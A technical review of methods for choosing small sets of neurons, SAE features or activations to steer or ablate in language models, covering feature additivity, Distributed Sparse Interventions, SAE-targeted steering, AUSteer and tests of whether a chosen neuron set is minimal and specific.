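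Gong, Lu and colleagues (July 2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, tested whether specific heads in GPT-2 small act as backups. They ablated the three heads that normally copy the correct name in IOI. The margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while eight known backup heads raised their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Synergy between two ablations can therefore be a sign that the components are redundant. Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, also report synergy outside attention heads, between two MLP weight rows in a DNA model whose joint effect exceeds the sum of their individual effects.

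Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same value as an irrelevant component on every score computed from the intact model. Their own score measures how much a head's ablation effect grows once the main heads are removed. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. Holding the normalisation factors fixed raised this to 98%, so rescaling does not explain the backups. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups.

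The evidence is much weaker outside this well-studied circuit. Across twelve tests on four mechanisms, the score's average rank correlation with measured repair was only 0.12. These experiments also ablate components, so they are most relevant to edits meant to remove a behaviour. They don't test whether later layers resist an added direction in the same way.

### How additive SAE features are

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (October 2026), Ma, Mei and Sala measured interactions among many features at once. For each prompt, they took the 16 features with the highest values at one layer and token position. They kept a random subset S, including each feature with probability ½, and subtracted the contributions zᵢdᵢ of the others among the 16. They left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. They then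 ran the remaining layers to get a readout g(S).

The SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) is the share of the variation in g that the best model of a given order leaves unexplained. For an additive model a(S), which has a constant and one coefficient per feature,

SAR₁ = average of (g(S) − a(S))² / variance of g(S)

SAR₂ is the same quantity for a model that also has a coefficient for each pair. For the redundant pair above, the four subsets give readouts of 0, 8, 8 and 8, with a variance of 12. The best additive model predicts 2, 6, 6 and 10. Each prediction is off by 2, so the mean squared error is 4 and SAR₁ = 4/12 = 0.33. SAR₁ is also 0.33 for the synergistic pair, and it is 0.83 for the interfering pair.

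The coefficients in this example are 4 and 4, although each edit alone has an effect of 8. A low SAR₁ means that some additive model fits well across the sampled subsets, but adding up effects measured one at a time, or estimated from gradients, may not work as well.

To choose a set, the additive model only has to put the candidates in the right order, and Ma and colleagues prove that SAR limits ordering errors too. For two independently drawn subsets whose true readouts differ by Δg, the pair contributes (Δg)² if the model puts it in the wrong order or predicts equal readouts, and zero otherwise. The ordering error is the average contribution divided by twice the variance of g. If two readouts differ by 5, reversing them or predicting them to be equal requires an error of at least 5 in the predicted difference. The squared differences on these pairs therefore cannot exceed the squared prediction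 errors, so the ordering error of the best additive model is at most SAR₁. It can be far smaller, and in the redundant example it is zero because the model reverses no pair whose readouts differ.

The main experiments covered 18 settings: three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) and six behaviours, including copying a name, subject–verb agreement, recalling facts and IOI. Ma and colleagues sampled 384 subsets per prompt, fitted on 256 and tested on the other 128. Median SAR₁ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so an additive model typically explained more than 90% of the variation. It also ranked unseen subsets well already, with an average rank correlation between predicted and measured readouts, which they call rank fidelity, of 0.978. Adding pair terms raised this average to 0.996 and improved the ranking in all 18 settings. A model with 120 random triple terms in place of the 120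 pair terms did worse in every setting, so the gain did not come merely from having more coefficients.

These settings favoured additivity because they used fairly late layers. For factual recall in Mistral-7B, the median SAR₁ was 0.27 at layer 8 and 0.055 at layer 24. Subtracting only half of each contribution also lowered the median SAR₁ in eight of nine settings, as the curvature formula would suggest.

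Ma and colleagues compared the SAE features with random rotations spanning the same 16-dimensional space and having the same total contribution. The SAE features had a lower median SAR₁ in all 18 settings, though the gap varied from large (0.022 against 0.120 for agreement in Mistral-7B) to negligible (0.065 against 0.066 for number comparison in the same model). Random rotations are a weak baseline, however. Keeping one rotated coordinate can mean setting two features to two thirds of their normal values and another to minus one third of its normal value, which may take the model further from its usual activations. The comparison also leaves open whether neurons, attention heads or gradient-based directions are more or less additive than SAE features.

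### Steering with sixteen features at once

Effects were much less additive in the one experiment that added directions. Ma and colleagues took 16 features that CorrSteer had selected for Llama-3.1 8B, each at a different layer, and kept their published strengths. They measured 1,024 of the 65,536 possible combinations on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice benchmark than MMLU. They used half of the measured combinations for fitting and half for testing.

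| Model of the combined effect | Unexplained variation | Rank fidelity | Ordering error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.642 | 0.587 | 0.144 |
| Pairwise | 0.389 | 0.779 | 0.061 |

The additive model explained only about a third of the variation in accuracy on unseen combinations. Two differences from the earlier settings could account for this, though the experiment does not separate their effects. The edits were spread over layers 12 to 30, so edits in earlier layers changed the inputs to later ones. Also, accuracy changes only when the top answer changes, so smooth shifts in logits become jumps in accuracy.

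The improvement from adding pair terms was also uneven. Rank fidelity rose in ten of the 14 subject areas (from 0.317 to 0.713 in chemistry, for example) but fell in the other four (from 0.506 to 0.416 in law). Adding pair terms increased the unexplained variation in five areas, which points to fitting error because this could not happen with unlimited data. Rank fidelity also does not measure how much accuracy the top-ranked combination would gain. According to the abstract, the choice of features improved on five benchmarks, but the body of the paper gives steering results only for MMLU-Pro.

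The most encouraging result for small sets comes from a check with fewer features and fewer measurements. SAR₁ was 0.26 with six steering features, 0.50 with eight and 0.78 with 16. The choice of features also changed, so set size may not be the only cause, but smaller sets have fewer possible interactions between features.

### Whether features combine non-additively in the activation itself

An SAE's decoder is additive by construction, so the interactions above arise in the layers after it. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, make the separate claim that features may already combine non-additively in the activation. Their decoder adds products of feature values to the usual sum:

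ĥ = b + Σ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼb_ij + λ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼz_k c_ijk

Here λ₂ and λ₃ are learned weights, and a, b_ij and c_ijk are directions for single features, pairs and triples. A "star" feature and a "coffee" feature could produce a third direction for Starbucks when both are active, whereas an ordinary SAE would need a dedicated Starbucks feature. If this is right, raising "coffee" changes the activation in a different direction depending on whether "star" is active. To limit the number of parameters, all the pair directions share a small set of components, typically 64.

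The learned pair strengths had almost no correlation with how often the features occurred together (0.06), while the covariance of ordinary SAE features had a correlation of 0.82. A language model rated about 12% of 70,000 strongly interacting pairs as highly interpretable combinations. This supports the product terms as a useful description of meaning, but it is weaker evidence that the model being studied multiplies concepts, since reconstruction error was lower than with ordinary SAEs in only three of twelve comparisons.

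In their steering test, Koromilas and colleagues added the sum of two single-feature directions to GPT-2 small and left out the product term. Their features raised the target word more than ordinary SAE features did for 21 of 27 concepts. This suggests that training with product terms gives better single directions. But the test did not use the pair directions as edits, so it does not settle the question either.

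### Choosing a set with a pairwise model

To fit a pairwise model, an experimenter fixes each candidate's strength, applies random subsets of the candidates, and records the readout. Least squares then gives a constant θ₀, a coefficient θᵢ for each candidate and a coefficient θᵢⱼ for each pair:

g(S) ≈ θ₀ + Σ θᵢ + Σ θᵢⱼ

with both sums running over members of S. Suppose the single coefficients are 5 for A, 5 for B and 3 for C, and the pair coefficients are −4 for A and B, 0 for A and C, and 1 for B and C. An additive model with the same single coefficients would choose A and B as the strongest pair, with a predicted rise of 10. The pairwise model predicts 6 for that pair, 8 for A and C, and 9 for B and C. With 16 candidates, a computer can score all 65,536 subsets in this way almost instantly, keep the smallest ones predicted to hit the target, and test those in the real model.

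The measurements are the main cost. A pairwise model of n candidates has 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 coefficients. For 16 candidates that makes 137. With 160 measured subsets, Ma and colleagues found that the pairwise model ranked better than the additive one in only nine of 18 settings. With 224 it did so in all of them. The last column below assumes the same ratio of about 1.6 subsets per coefficient for larger libraries:

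| Candidates | Coefficients | Subsets to measure |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 137 | 224 |
| 50 | 1,276 | about 2,100 |
| 200 | 20,101 | about 33,000 |
| 576 | 166,177 | about 272,000 |

Each subset needs a run on every prompt, so 200 candidates and 64 prompts would take about 2.1 million runs. The sampled subsets should also be similar to the sets under consideration. Including each of the 200 candidates with probability ½ gives sets of about 100 features, which tell us little about sets of four. Sampling sets of about four solves this, but any given pair then appears in only about one subset in 2,500.

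It is more practical to use the effect table to cut the library to about 20 candidates first, then model pairs only among those. Interaction scores computed from the dictionary might help decide which pairs to measure. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) ranks pairs this way for crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on several layers together. After the features were clustered by interaction strength, GPT-4o picked a cluster's missing member from five descriptions 66% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

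Zhang's nonlinear greedy search measures each new candidate with the current set in place, so the result includes interactions of every order between the candidate and the set. The search therefore needs no pairwise model. It can still miss a synergistic pair, because neither member looks useful without the other.

An additive model is often good enough for shortlisting, especially when the edits are small, act at one late layer and are judged by a logit margin. But its success on artificial test models is poor evidence that it works elsewhere. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interactions between a component and its bypass in 99 of 129 transformers compiled from hand-written programs, a common test bed for circuit-finding methods.

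The experimenter can check directly whether effects add up by applying a few dozen random sets of the intended size and comparing the measured effects with the sums from the effect table. Ma and colleagues' theorem applies to any prediction, including these sums, and to any way of sampling the sets. If the variance of the prediction errors is 5% of the variance of the measured effects, the ordering error is at most 5%, apart from sampling error. With a dozen candidates, the experimenter can measure all 4,096 subsets and doesn't need a model of their interactions.

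## Optimising the set and its strengths in the running model

With tens of thousands of candidates, an experimenter cannot measure every subset or fit a pairwise model. A more practical way to account for interactions is to apply a provisional edit, re-estimate all the effects in the edited model, and then revise the set and its strengths. Distributed Sparse Interventions (DSI), which Ernst and colleagues published in July 2026, takes this approach.

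They argue for it first by showing that one-off estimates can fail. In Llama 3.2 3B, they took the 16 neurons with the highest estimated effects on English–French translation and edited some of them singly and in pairs. Editing some neurons lowered the correct answer's logit even though their estimated effects were positive. The logit also responded nonlinearly to edit strength, and in the pairs it peaked when the two neurons were edited at different strengths.

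### Distributed Sparse Interventions, line by line

DSI is meant to make a model perform a task that it would otherwise need examples to recognise. A 10-shot prompt contains ten solved examples and then a query, such as "Ecuador". A 0-shot prompt contains only the query, so the model has to guess that the answer should be a capital city. The candidates for editing are the coordinates of all attention-head outputs at the last token, which number between 69,632 and 147,456 depending on the model.

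The first line of the algorithm computes how much the examples shift each neuron:

a⁻ = (average activation on 10-shot prompts) − (average activation on 0-shot prompts)

This sets each neuron's unit of strength, so that a strength of 1 moves it as far as ten examples do on average. The second line computes g, the average gradient of the correct answer's readout on the 0-shot prompts. The third multiplies the two, neuron by neuron, to get the estimated effects e = g × a⁻. The fourth gives the n neurons with the highest estimates a strength of 1 and all others a strength of 0.

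The remaining lines repeat one step up to t times. Each step searches for strengths s that maximise the average readout when the model runs with s × a⁻ added to its activations. At most n strengths may be nonzero, and s must stay close to its previous value. The algorithm then returns s.

The gradient in the second line is modified because an ordinary gradient describes a tiny change, whereas a⁻ may be large. Ernst and colleagues use three rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for tracing an output back to its causes. For activation functions, they replace the slope with the ratio of output to input. For example, the SiLU function returns −0.28 at an input of −1.28, where its slope is zero. An ordinary gradient would show no effect for any edit that acts through this point, but the ratio is 0.22.

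One rule halves the gradient of each factor in a product, such as attention weights times values. If the factors are 2 and 3, multiplying each by its ordinary gradient gives 6 for each, or 12 in total. Halving the gradients brings the total back to 6, the actual product. Another rule treats the scale factor in normalisation as a constant. All three rules change only the backward pass, so the model's outputs stay the same.

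The repeated step uses ZeroFPR, an optimiser for functions with many local peaks. It takes a gradient step, then keeps the n largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Suppose n = 2 and three neurons have strengths (1, 1, 0). If the gradient step adds (−0.4, 0.3, 0.8), the result is (0.6, 1.3, 0.8), which the optimiser reduces to (0, 1.3, 0.8). The third neuron replaces the first, and the strengths change in the same step. Matching pursuit could not make this swap because it never drops a candidate.

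Each search runs for at most 50 steps and can get stuck at a local peak, so Ernst and colleagues run ten searches, one starting from the set in line four and nine from random strengths. The experimenter sets the size n in advance as an upper limit, so finding a small set means repeating the whole procedure for several values of n. The objective has no term for side effects or energy. DSI addresses only the first of the three conditions in Zhang's acceptance test.

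### Results on twelve tasks

Ernst and colleagues tested DSI on 12 tasks. In six "abstractive" tasks, the answer is not in the prompt, such as naming Quito as the capital of Ecuador. In six "extractive" tasks, the model has to pick the answer out of the prompt, such as naming the fruit among "date, penguin, reindeer". They fitted each edit on 100 prompts of each type, tested it on up to 200 new 0-shot prompts, and counted an answer as correct if its first token was right.

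For comparison, they used function vectors, a method by Todd and colleagues that averages the outputs of the most influential attention heads and adds the result to the residual stream. They could not use function vectors on Gemma 3 because it has an extra normalisation layer. Two further comparisons drop parts of DSI. Both keep the neurons from line four and fit a single strength for all of them, and one also uses the ordinary gradient. The table shows average accuracy, with the abstractive result before the extractive one.

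| Edit | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 / 0.28 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.01 / 0.12 |
| Function vector at a third of the depth | 0.36 / 0.43 | 0.16 / 0.41 | – |
| Function vector at the best layer | 0.57 / 0.63 | 0.33 / 0.43 | – |
| 64 neurons, ordinary gradient, no refinement | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.59 / 0.51 | 0.74 / 0.78 |
| 64 neurons, modified gradient, no refinement | 0.66 / 0.73 | 0.53 / 0.65 | 0.72 / 0.74 |
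| 64 neurons, full DSI | 0.89 / 0.98 | 0.87 / 0.98 | 0.86 / 0.96 |
| As many neurons as stream dimensions, full DSI | 0.90 / 0.99 | 0.89 / 0.99 | 0.89 / 0.99 |

Increasing the set from 64 neurons to several thousand raised accuracy by at most three percentage points. Smaller sets were less reliable on average. Eight refined neurons reached an accuracy of 0.51 to 0.63 on the abstractive tasks, about twice that of eight unrefined neurons. Still, many individual tasks needed only 4 to 32 neurons.

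Refinement accounts for most of the improvement. Averaged over the six columns of results, it raised accuracy at 64 neurons from 0.67 to 0.92. The modified gradient raised average accuracy only from 0.64 to 0.67 and lowered it in three of the six columns, so the claim that both parts contribute consistently is too strong. Ernst and colleagues tested removing the modified gradient only in the version without refinement, so it is unclear whether it helps the full method.

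Refinement changes both which neurons are in the set and how strongly each one moves. A substantial fraction of the refined neurons were not in the initial set, but the comparison does not show how well the initial 64 would have done with individually fitted strengths. If they had done nearly as well as the refined set, the difficult part would be setting the strengths rather than choosing the neurons.

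DSI's advantage over function vectors also comes partly from training. DSI adjusts its strengths to make the correct answers more likely, while a function vector is an average not optimised for the task. A dense vector trained on the same answers would be a fairer comparison.

Spreading the neurons over many layers helped small sets. When Ernst and colleagues restricted DSI to one layer, a third of the way through the model, it still worked with 64 or more neurons but did substantially worse with fewer. That layer may have been a poor choice, since moving the function vector from the same depth to the best layer doubled its accuracy on abstractive tasks with Qwen3. Some of the gain from spreading neurons out may therefore come from access to better layers.

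### Concepts in open-ended text

Ernst and colleagues also tried DSI on longer answers, using 500 concepts for each of two Gemma-2 models and the *AxBench* scoring (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). For each concept, they had 72 answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include it and 72 ordinary answers from the unedited model. They fitted the edit to the first group with cross-entropy and applied it at every token except the start marker. To save compute, they cut the search to two restarts and 30 steps.

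DSI scored about as well as recent dense methods when it used as many neurons as the stream has dimensions (2,304 in the 2B model and 3,584 in the 9B model), and it did as well with 1,024. With 64 neurons it scored lower, but still about as well as dense baselines. Adding a concept to free text without spoiling the answer therefore seems to take more neurons than the twelve tasks did.

The sets that DSI finds for different concepts share a surprising number of neurons. Ernst and colleagues examined 150 text concepts for which an edit of 256 neurons in Gemma-2-9B had scored above 0.75. Although the concepts ranged from grammar to musical instruments, 81 neurons each appeared in more than 80% of the edits. An average edit therefore contains at least 65 of these neurons, a quarter of its members, which suggests that the set DSI finds for one concept is not specific to that concept.

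Ernst and colleagues suggest that the 81 shared neurons support a general process for expressing concepts in text. However, GPT-4o-mini wrote all the positive training examples and Gemma wrote all the negative ones, so some of these neurons may instead shift the style of the answer towards GPT-4o-mini's. Editing the shared neurons without the concept-specific ones would help to distinguish these explanations.

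The rest of each set does carry information about the concept. Grouping the edits by how many neurons they shared produced 26 clusters covering 135 of the 150 concepts. Many clusters make sense, such as one on legal cases and court orders, but others don't, such as the first on the list, which combines real estate, past-tense verbs and hadron physics. Two edits can also give the same neuron different strengths, so the overlap understates how far the edits differ.

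### Several features combined into one vector

Methods based on SAE features usually optimise a single vector at one layer. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) wanted a vector that increases a chosen feature's activation in the text the model goes on to write. Adding the feature's own direction may not do this. One feature in Gemma-2-2B was active on months such as "January", but steering with it made the model write the digits of years. The feature responded only to months that follow a day, where a year often comes next.

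Their method, SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS), therefore measures effects on the output. They add a vector at layer 12, let the model write short texts, run those texts back through the model and record the average value of each SAE feature. Subtracting the averages for unsteered texts gives the effect of the vector. After doing this for 50,000 vectors, they fit a linear map:

ŷ = xM + b

Here x is a steering vector with 2,304 coordinates, and ŷ contains a predicted change for each of 16,384 features. To target feature j, they compute

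s = M_j / ‖M_j‖ − Mb / ‖Mb‖

and rescale s to length one. M_j is the column of M for feature j, which is the direction with the largest predicted effect on that feature per unit of length. The bias b represents changes that occur whichever vector is added, and the second term pushes against them.

This formula ignores the predicted effects on all the other features. It still scored much higher on average (0.36) than a solution that accounts for them using the pseudoinverse of M (0.12). Chalnev and colleagues attribute this to how they scaled the training vectors, each of which was just strong enough to raise the model's loss by 0.5. A direction that disturbs many features reaches that limit at a lower strength, so it has a smaller effect on the target. The map therefore already favours directions with few side effects.

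The SAE for Gemma-2-9B had no feature for London alone, so Chalnev and colleagues manually combined features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (Soo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) automates this choice with a method called FGAA. FGAA takes the difference in average feature values between desired and undesired examples. It then removes features active on more than 1% of tokens and those that respond most to the start marker. From the rest, it keeps the n₁ largest positive and n₂ largest negative differences. These form a target list v, and Mv replaces the single-feature term M_j in the formula.

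Soo and colleagues compared four methods on nine topics, including anger, weddings and London. Their score multiplies ratings for the topic and for coherence, each between 0 and 1:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE feature's own direction | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Difference of means | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| SAE-TS | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| FGAA | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Soo and colleagues tuned n₁ and n₂ in a sweep. FGAA was best on eight topics in the smaller model but only four in the larger one. All four methods sharply reduced accuracy on general knowledge questions at strengths between 50 and 150. Chalnev and colleagues' best strength for London in the 2B model was 100, which is within that range.

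The low scores for single features agree with AxBench. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts that benchmark's results and reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

A language model can also choose the features. In *Optimized Semantic Steering via Sparse Autoencoder Adapters*, Farhang, Erickson and Yue gave Claude Sonnet 4 a set of 24 examples of a task and asked it for ten concepts that would help solve the task. For each concept, they searched the labels of a 65,536-feature SAE for the two closest matches. For a commonsense task, the resulting 20 features included one labelled "connecting actions with their intended purposes or outcomes". An optimiser then tried 100 combinations of strengths in Llama-3.1-8B, scoring each on up to 500 training questions.

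On the commonsense task, the chosen features generalised much better than 20 random ones, so the labels were of some use. The best combinations were fitted in English but also helped in Portuguese and, to some extent, in Japanese and Chinese. On logical inference, two of the three best combinations beat the unsteered model. The gain on product reviews was small.

The baselines make these gains hard to judge. Farhang and colleagues add the SAE's reconstruction error back, so running the model through the SAE without steering should change nothing, but accuracy still fell from 0.706 to 0.622 on the commonsense training questions and rose from 0.682 to 0.701 on the test questions. The search also adjusts the strengths of 20 features, a number set by the method's design, and never tries removing any, so it doesn't show how many the task requires.

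### Sparse in features, dense in neurons

Adding twenty features at one layer still amounts to adding one dense vector. In Gemma-2-2B, editing one feature changes about 2,304 residual stream coordinates, and editing twenty changes the same ones. The altered stream then feeds into the later layers, changing the inputs to more than 100,000 MLP neurons. SAE-TS is even further from editing a small set of feature directions, because it starts from a short list of intended effects but M_j need not match any direction in the dictionary.

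Editing DSI's 64 neurons can also disturb the whole stream. Changing one coordinate of a head's output adds a multiple of a row of the output matrix to the stream, and that row is usually dense. The edit is therefore sparse only where the experimenter intervenes. DSI does gain 64 separately adjustable strengths at different depths, whereas a sum of features with fixed strengths has one direction and one depth.

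Whether to count features or neurons depends on the purpose of the count. Someone who wants to understand the edit may prefer three labelled features to 64 unlabelled neurons. But each feature involves thousands of the model's own units, so the three features are little help in finding which units are enough to produce a behaviour.

### Editing only part of a vector

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, start from dense edits and ask how much of the vector is needed. In Llama-2-7B, they steered one attention head while the model answered yes–no questions. Accuracy was 70.5% without steering and 73.7% when they edited all 128 coordinates of the head with an existing method. Editing coordinate 84 alone gave 74.5%, while editing some other coordinates made the model worse. The 0.8-point gain over the full edit is about one standard error for a test of this size,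 and coordinate 84 was the best of about 32 that they tried, so the result is stronger evidence that most of the edit was unnecessary than that editing one coordinate is better.

Their method, AUSteer, compares each activation on matched pairs of correct and incorrect answers. Let r⁺ be the share of pairs in which the activation is higher for the correct answer, and r⁻ the share in which it is lower. AUSteer ranks activations by the larger of the two and edits the top k:

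x → x(1 + αr⁺) if r⁺ > r⁻, and otherwise x → x(1 − αr⁻)

Counting pairs avoids favouring late layers, where activations tend to be larger. With α = 10, an activation with r⁺ = 0.9 is multiplied by 10, and one with r⁻ = 0.9 is multiplied by −8. Feng and colleagues say their scaling preserves the activation's sign, but when r⁻ is used, this is true only if αr⁻ is below 1. Their best values of α ranged from 8 to 100.

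The better of AUSteer's two variants raised Gemma-2-9B's average accuracy on five reasoning tasks from 78.2% to 84.0% by editing at most 100 activations. The best method that edits whole attention heads reached 82.1%. Editing randomly chosen activations gave only 79.1%, so it matters which activations are edited. The exact score used to rank them matters less, since ranking by average difference instead gave 83.1%.

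The best k varied erratically. For one commonsense task, it was 2, 64 and 100 in the three main models. Feng and colleagues chose k for accuracy, so these values do not show how few activations would have been enough. AUSteer also does not re-estimate effects after each edit. It tests the joint edit in the running model, but only to tune k and one overall strength.

How specific a set appears depends on what the experimenter compares it with. This helps explain why Feng and colleagues found very few activations shared between tasks, while Ernst and colleagues found 81 common neurons. Feng and colleagues' tasks include arithmetic, yes–no questions and detoxification, whereas Ernst and colleagues' concepts all involve the same kind of writing. Feng and colleagues' smaller sets (2 to 100, against 256) also leave less room for overlap.

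### Data, compute and overfitting

| Method | Data for one target | Main compute | Points edited | Main risk of overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSI, on tasks | 100 prompts with examples and 100 without | Up to 500 optimisation steps | 4–64 neurons | Free choice of neurons and a strength for each |
| SAE-TS | A target feature | Texts from 50,000 steered runs, once per layer | One dense vector | Strength chosen by test score |
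| FGAA | Desired and undesired examples | A few forward passes, plus the SAE-TS map | One dense vector | Feature counts tuned in a sweep |
| Features chosen by a language model | 24 examples and 500 training questions | Up to 50,000 generated answers | 20 features, one dense vector | Best 3 of 100 trials kept |
| AUSteer | Up to 1,000 answer pairs | About 15 minutes for seven tasks, plus a sweep | At most 100 activations | k and α tuned for each task |

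Running DSI for the full 500 steps on each of 100 prompts takes 50,000 forward and backward passes, not counting the extra trials that set the step length. SAE-TS needs much more computation up front. Chalnev and colleagues used 896 texts of 32 tokens to measure each individual feature, and at that rate 50,000 vectors would require about 1.4 billion generated tokens. After that, each new target takes only a matrix calculation, so the method suits hundreds of targets better than one.

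DSI has the most freedom to overfit, because it picks 64 places from up to 147,456 and fits 64 strengths using 100 prompts. Its high accuracy on new inputs suggests that it did not simply memorise the answers. But the test prompts used the same question-and-answer template as the fitting prompts, so an edit that worked only with that template would also have passed. AUSteer averaged 61.0% in Llama-2-7B when tuned on 100 examples and 61.3% with the full sweep, so its results do not seem to depend much on extensive tuning.

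DSI is the best suited of these methods to finding a small joint edit, because it is the only one that limits the number of neurons while refitting their strengths in the edited model. An experimenter who also cares about side effects could add preservation prompts to its objective, but each step would then require more passes through the model.

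## Testing whether the chosen set is minimal and specific

A search such as DSI finds a set that works, but it does not show that every member is needed or that no other neurons would work. Goodfire's Lion King demonstration, described in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), leaves both questions open. Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about the film with "Scar", the lion who killed Simba's father. Goodfire removed 18 neurons that it had found in an attribution graph (a map of how components contribute to an answer), and the model answered "Simba" instead. The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 after this removal, compared with 0.91 after Goodfire removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

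This is a causal experiment with a sensible control, but the public write-up doesn't explain why there are 18 neurons, how they were removed, or what smaller groups do. Perhaps four of them, or a different four, would have been enough. The neurons might also have a similar effect on questions about other subjects, in which case they would have little to do with the film.

Yavuz investigated these questions with groups of 12 neurons in four small models. The work's main strength is that Yavuz measured every subset of each group. It is a single-author preprint from November 2026, and its main study used at most 11 questions per model. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's own neurons because the 32B model did not fit in the available memory.

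### Leaving members out

The check that takes the least compute is to leave out one member at a time, restoring its normal activation while the rest stay edited. If the remaining edits fail, and the test is monotone (adding members never makes a working set fail), then every working subset of the chosen set contains that member. A working subset without it would still work after adding the other remaining members, but that is the combination that just failed.

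Testing a set by leaving out one feature at a time can make useful features look unnecessary. Suppose the set is {1, 2, 3, 4} and editing either {1, 2} or {3, 4} is enough. Leaving out any one feature still leaves a working pair, so none of the four looks necessary. Removing features cumulatively avoids this problem and ends at {1, 2} or {3, 4}, depending on the order.

If the test is monotone, one more run shows whether the group contains one minimal set or several. This run edits only the core, meaning the members that proved indispensable. If the core works, it is the only subset-minimal set, because every working set contains it. If it fails, there are at least two. The procedure takes 13 runs per prompt in total for 12 neurons, and would take 19 for Goodfire's 18.

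If edits can interfere with one another, these shortcuts may give the wrong answer. Yavuz first checked minimality by removing only single neurons, then corrected the check to cover all smaller subsets. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, which would take 41 seconds per prompt to test at 100 forward passes a second. Eighteen have 262,144, which would take 44 minutes. DSI's 64 neurons have 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so the experimenter can only remove neurons cumulatively in several random orders and sample subsets of each size, which may reveal smaller sets that work but cannot rule them out.

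The full table of subsets also shows whether any working sets are disjoint, meaning that they share no neurons. If two working sets are disjoint, no single neuron is indispensable. There may also be no indispensable neuron when all the working sets overlap. For example, if the minimal sets are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, every two of them share a neuron, but no neuron is in all three.

### Random sets and values from other prompts

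Comparing the chosen set with random neurons shows whether the choice of neurons matters. The random sets should have the same number of neurons in each layer and receive the same edit. Several random sets are better than one, since a single set may be unusually weak or strong. Yavuz drew only one random set per question. Even with many sets, the test is easy to pass, because most neurons have little effect on any particular answer.

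Yavuz's first study shows how a group can pass this test without containing anything specific to the question. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capitals by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons from two layers according to the effect of setting them to zero. The readout was the correct letter's logit minus the other letter's.

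Setting all 12 neurons to zero lowered this margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons barely changed it. The neurons' individual effects added up almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). Subsets ranked by effect in nearly the same order on rephrased questions, and zeroing all 12 neurons lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. For eight of the original ten questions, disjoint subsets each produced at least half of the full effect.

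Yavuz then replaced the same 12 activations with their values from other capital questions. The median change in the margin was at most 1%, and using their average values over other questions made no difference either.

The explanation is that these activations hardly vary. Their typical size was 2.53, but on any one question they typically differed from their average over the other questions by only 0.12. We can write such an activation as

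a(x) = c + d(x)

where c is the constant part and d(x) is the part that depends on the question x. Zeroing removes both parts, while swapping in a value from another question changes only d. Zeroing therefore moves the neuron about 20 times as far.

If the group encoded the answer "Paris", its activations would have to differ between a question about France and one about Sweden, and swapping the activations between those questions should disturb the answer. A signal that is almost the same on every question cannot identify the right answer, even if the model depends on it as it depends on a bias term. One neuron in layer 14 had the largest individual effect on all 20 questions, and it still had the largest effect on the original ten when Yavuz swapped the two options. It probably supports something that all the questions share, such as the answer format.

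Like any resampling, the swap preserves whatever the donor prompts share, including the fact that the answer should be a capital. The result is therefore evidence against content specific to one question, but not against content specific to the task. Testing for task-specific content would require donors that use the same two-option format to ask about something else, such as currencies.

### From "Scar" to "Simba" in three smaller models

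Yavuz's second study uses questions that take two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model must first identify Simba, called the bridge, and then Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 of these chains and tested them on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The models could recall nearly all the individual facts, but each answered only 11 or 12 of the two-step questions correctly in their main phrasing. They often gave the bridge as the answer, so an edit that produces "Simba" pushes them towards a mistake they already tend to make.

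The neuron analysis includes only chains that the model had solved with a margin of at least 1. The margin is now the logit of the answer's first token minus the logit of the bridge's first token. For each chain, Yavuz estimated every neuron's effect on the margin, measured the top 300 individually, and chose the six strongest by measurement plus the next six by estimate. The edit replaces these 12 neurons' activations at the last token with those from a run on the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" An answer flips if the margin becomes negative.

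| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains flipped by the 12 chosen neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Chains where the written answer starts with the bridge | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Chains flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Smallest flipping subset (median) | 1–6 neurons (4) | 1–8 neurons (2) | 1–7 neurons (2) |
| Flipped chains with disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
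| Fit of a scaled additive model (R²) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Fall in margin as a multiple of its normal size | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Same measure, with the same neurons patched on other chains | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

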